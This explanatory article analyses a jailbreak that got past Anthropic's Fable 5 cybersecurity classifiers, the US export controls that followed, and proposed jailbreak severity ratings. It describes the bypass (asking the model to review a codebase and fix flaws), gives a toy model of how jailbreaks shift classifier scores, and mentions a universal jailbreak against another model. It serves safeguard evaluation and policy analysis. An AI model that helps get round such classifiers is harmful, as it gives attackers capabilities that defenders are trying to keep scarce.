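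Amazon researchers soon got past some of them. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials that Thursday, two days after the release, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. One source said the government had asked for the company's feedback. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

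The two sides describe the next day differently. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it, with no earlier mention of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the deadline came at the end of talks in which officials hadn't explained the threat.

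On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, so the company suspended both models for everyone.

Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, returned first. On 26 June, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use it again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work had "yielded significant progress", as O'Brien reported. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials trusted vetted customers more than they trusted Fable 5's classifiers. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

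By then, Anthropic had trained its new classifier. The company says the technique in Amazon's report still gets through in less than 1% of cases, and that even then the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would perform against a different one.

### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its 12 June statement, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. It also said the vulnerabilities in a demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

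Anthropic later reported that, in its tests of this claim, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one exploit that Amazon had got from Fable 5.

Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert and former chief security officer at Facebook's parent company, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. He told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. Stamos has a commercial interest in the field as chief product officer at Corridor, an AI security company, but his review is the best outside support for Anthropic's claim.

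The government's concerns went beyond the flaws in Amazon's report. Officials had worried about Anthropic's models since the company warned earlier in the year that Mythos could find software flaws that hackers might use against critical networks. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, said there was "some truth" to the alarm, though he blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for spreading it.

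According to Semafor, officials also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same technique, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic disputed this, saying that officials had never raised Chinese access with the company and that it blocks access to its products in China. The block is weak evidence against the suspicion, because Anthropic itself accuses Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach Claude.

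A senior official gave another reason two days after the order, saying that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the vulnerabilities and damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Showing that Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit doesn't answer this complaint, which is about Anthropic's conduct.

Anthropic's tests also leave open whether the bypass would work on difficult flaws, where Fable 5's underlying model is much stronger than its rivals. The tests compared what Amazon got out of Fable 5 with what other models could produce, and the flaws involved were fairly simple. Testers could find out by trying the same technique on Fable 5 with vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe a test of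 this kind. The post also omits how many attempts the weaker models needed and whether the testers told them where to look.

Some safeguard researchers think narrow jailbreaks deserve more concern than Anthropic gave the one in the Fable 5 case. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that even a limited jailbreak is dangerous in a high-risk subject, and cites this case as an example. But the case mainly shows that a narrow jailbreak can alarm a government, and it is disputed whether this one would have helped an attacker.

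Even some supporters of export controls criticised the order. Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out", because it barred Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from doing research. The order could have been a poor remedy even if the bypass had been serious.

The available evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's researchers obtained, but it is much weaker on how far someone else could have taken the technique. If the technique could go no further, the new classifier's extra false alarms made Fable 5 less useful to programmers without taking any capability away from attackers.

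### The safety margin

Anthropic called the bypass "minor" because of how it sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, which it described in a post published after Fable 5 returned. "Dual use" refers to work that both attackers and defenders do.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, most work on malware | Block all of it |
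| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can better restrict access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow much of it but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, studying logs, investigating an attack | Allow it, apart from false alarms |

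Two of the categories cover finding vulnerabilities, and they differ in whether other models can do the same. Anthropic therefore uses the availability of alternatives to decide what to block, as well as to judge a bypass.

A simplified model shows how blocking some probably harmless requests helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks every score above *t*. All the truly harmful requests score above *h*, and a jailbreak lowers any request's score by *d*. The harmful requests all stay blocked as long as:

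*d* ≤ *h* − *t*

The right-hand side is the safety margin. If *h* is 0.8 and *t* is 0.5, a jailbreak that lowers scores by 0.2 lets through requests that would normally score up to 0.7, none of which are harmful. If the company had set *t* at 0.7 to annoy fewer customers, the same jailbreak would let through requests that normally score up to 0.9, including some harmful ones.

A minor jailbreak works only for requests within the margin or for the ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets a specific kind of harmful request past the classifier, however wide the margin is for other requests. Anthropic considers narrow harmful jailbreaks typically low to moderate in severity, because an attacker can do only a few things with each one.

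Real classifiers sometimes give a harmful request a low score by mistake, and a jailbreak may disguise some requests far better than others. A wide margin makes serious failures less likely but can't rule them out.

Amazon's results only partly fit the description of a minor jailbreak. Finding simple flaws that other models can also find is low-risk dual use, so it falls in the margin. The single exploit demonstration is harder to place there, because writing exploits is on Anthropic's high-risk list and the company says it blocks automatic exploit generation. Anthropic's definition of a minor jailbreak leaves some room for ambiguous requests, but calling the demonstration minor depends mostly on the finding that every other model could write the same code.

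### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In July, Anthropic published a draft of the severity scale it had begun during the dispute. The scale has five levels, from "informational" to "critical", each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities is rated informational without further scoring.

Otherwise, the scores set a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed weakness.

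The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. The framework resembles Anthropic's draft, and Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm whether Anthropic helped write it. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test this version on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December.

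The framework has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The table gives the two ends of each scale as Tom's Hardware describes them. The last column is an illustrative, unofficial scoring of the Fable 5 bypass based on public accounts.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Fable 5 bypass |
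|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards | 0, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign | About 1: several flaws and one exploit |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant guidance from a skilled person | A novice can use it to automate an attack with little effort | 1 or 2: simple requests, but the attacker still has to build the attack |
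| Ease of discovery | Needs a large budget, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up | 1 or 2: experts found it within two days, but the recipe wasn't public |

The capability gain score limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the overall rating. If it were 0, the bypass would get the lowest rating whatever its other scores, and the developer would handle it under its ordinary policies. If someone showed that the same technique could find flaws that other models can't, the capability gain score might rise to 2 or 3 and raise the overall rating too. Evidence that a Chinese group had already used the technique would raise the score for ease of discovery but not for capability gain.

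The framework would have shown the two sides which test to run, and it might have helped officials see that not every bypass is dangerous, but it wouldn't have settled the argument in June by itself.

### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what other tools exist when someone scores a jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak, producing identical model behaviour, would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

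The framework measures how much a single jailbreak adds to the danger from tools attackers already have, so a low score doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless. Attackers may be able to do far more damage with ordinary tools in 2028 than in 2026, yet a jailbreak that only matched those tools would still score zero. Governments would need a separate measure of how dangerous the available tools are, just as they would for a series of open-weight releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

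The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps attackers flood a website with traffic. The jailbreak adds little if they can buy that service or get help from a less guarded model. Comparing jailbreaks with this baseline is a sensible way to decide which to fix first, but it means a company can make its competitors' jailbreaks less severe by leaving its own model unprotected.

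*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) also points out that when one model refuses, an attacker can move to the next, but it concludes that strong safeguards at one company aren't enough.

Some arithmetic shows how much the weaker company matters. Suppose two models can do the same harmful task, and an attacker has a chance *a* of getting past the first and, independently, a chance *b* of getting past the second. The chance of getting past at least one is:

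1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

If *a* is 5% and *b* is 90%, the attacker succeeds 90.5% of the time. Making the first model impossible to break would only reduce this to 90%, while making the second as hard to break as the first would reduce it to just under 10%. Either company can truthfully say that attackers could use the other model, but if both leave their safeguards unchanged for that reason, the task stays easy.

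This reasoning applies only to tasks that both models can do, so a model's safeguards matter more the more capable it is than its rivals. FAR.AI didn't check whether answers were correct, so its results don't show that someone whose request Fable 5 refused would get equally good help from Grok 4.5.

Strong safeguards at two companies may not keep a task out of attackers' reach either. AI Frontiers reports that a universal jailbreak has since made GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI's search, help with cyberattacks.

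### How far open-weight models trail

Other companies can improve their safeguards, but nobody can restore the safeguards of a model that people have already downloaded. How long a closed model's safeguards can keep an ability scarce therefore depends heavily on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

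Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match its cyber abilities between early August and early November 2026. With the same lag, they would match those of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released in June, between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

These dates are rough. A lag measured on two models may not hold for the next ones, and if Mythos is as far ahead in cybersecurity as Anthropic claims, other models could take longer to catch up. A model can also match another's test scores and still be less reliable in a long attack. But removing the open-weight model's refusal training wouldn't add much time, because attackers can usually do it quickly and cheaply.

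The lag also limits how long a jailbreak stays serious. A jailbreak that scored 3 for capability gain on the day of a model's release might score 0 less than a year later, even if the developer never fixed it, because attackers could get the same help from a model running on their own computers.

### Whether a few months is enough

The lag matters to defenders because it helps to set the length of the adaptation buffer:

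adaptation buffer = date attackers can use the capability cheaply − date defenders learn of it

Attackers need only one easy route to a capable model. The buffer ends when an open-weight model catches up, or earlier if someone shares a universal jailbreak, leaks the weights or releases an equally capable closed model with poor safeguards. Four to seven months is therefore closer to the longest delay that safeguards on a leading cyber model can provide than to the delay defenders should expect.

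Defenders can also lengthen the buffer by learning of a capability sooner. After the Fable 5 episode, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. A month's warning before release helps the defenders who receive it as much as an extra month of lag would.

How much they can do in that time depends on how fast they work. Suppose they fix a share *f* of the remaining software flaws each month. After *m* months, the share still unfixed is:

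(1 − *f*)^*m*

If defenders fixed 10% of the remaining flaws each month, they would fix about 34% of all the flaws in four months and 52% in seven. At 20% a month, they would fix 59% in four months. In this example, doubling the repair speed fixes more flaws than extending the buffer by three months.

Project Glasswing's backlog suggests that repair is the slow part. Developers made about 9,300 patches in the project's first six months. At that pace, dealing with all 33,000 critical or high-severity flaws would take about 21 months if each patch fixed one flaw. That is three to five times as long as the lag, though it could take much less time if many patches fix several flaws or developers get faster.

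A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit by studying a patch or a public vulnerability report. Releasing a patch can therefore temporarily increase the risk to a hospital or local government that updates its software slowly.

Even so, a few months can help defenders a lot. They can start with the most dangerous flaws in the most widely used software, so the first third of the repairs may prevent much more than a third of the damage. An attacker who starts after those repairs has to look for other flaws, using a model that defenders have already run on the same code.

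The buffer is less useful when defenders can't use the model. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, about a sixth of a four-month lead. During that time, neither attackers nor defenders could use the model, while other developers kept working on their own. Some security companies still had the older Mythos Preview, so the suspension didn't stop all defensive work.

A delay of this length probably helps less in biology, because developing, testing and distributing a new vaccine usually takes far longer than seven months, while a company can repair software within days. Defenders could still use the time for quicker steps, such as tightening checks on who can buy dangerous materials. The lag in biology may also be different, since the Institute's estimate of four to seven months covers only cyber tasks.

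Once the buffer has ended, blocking the same task on the closed model mostly hinders honest users. Anthropic's rule for vulnerability finding already allows for this, since a flaw that other widely available models can find no longer counts as high-risk. To apply the rule well, a company would have to keep testing what open-weight models can do with their refusal training removed. If it relaxed its safeguards too early, it would give attackers the help it had been trying to delay.
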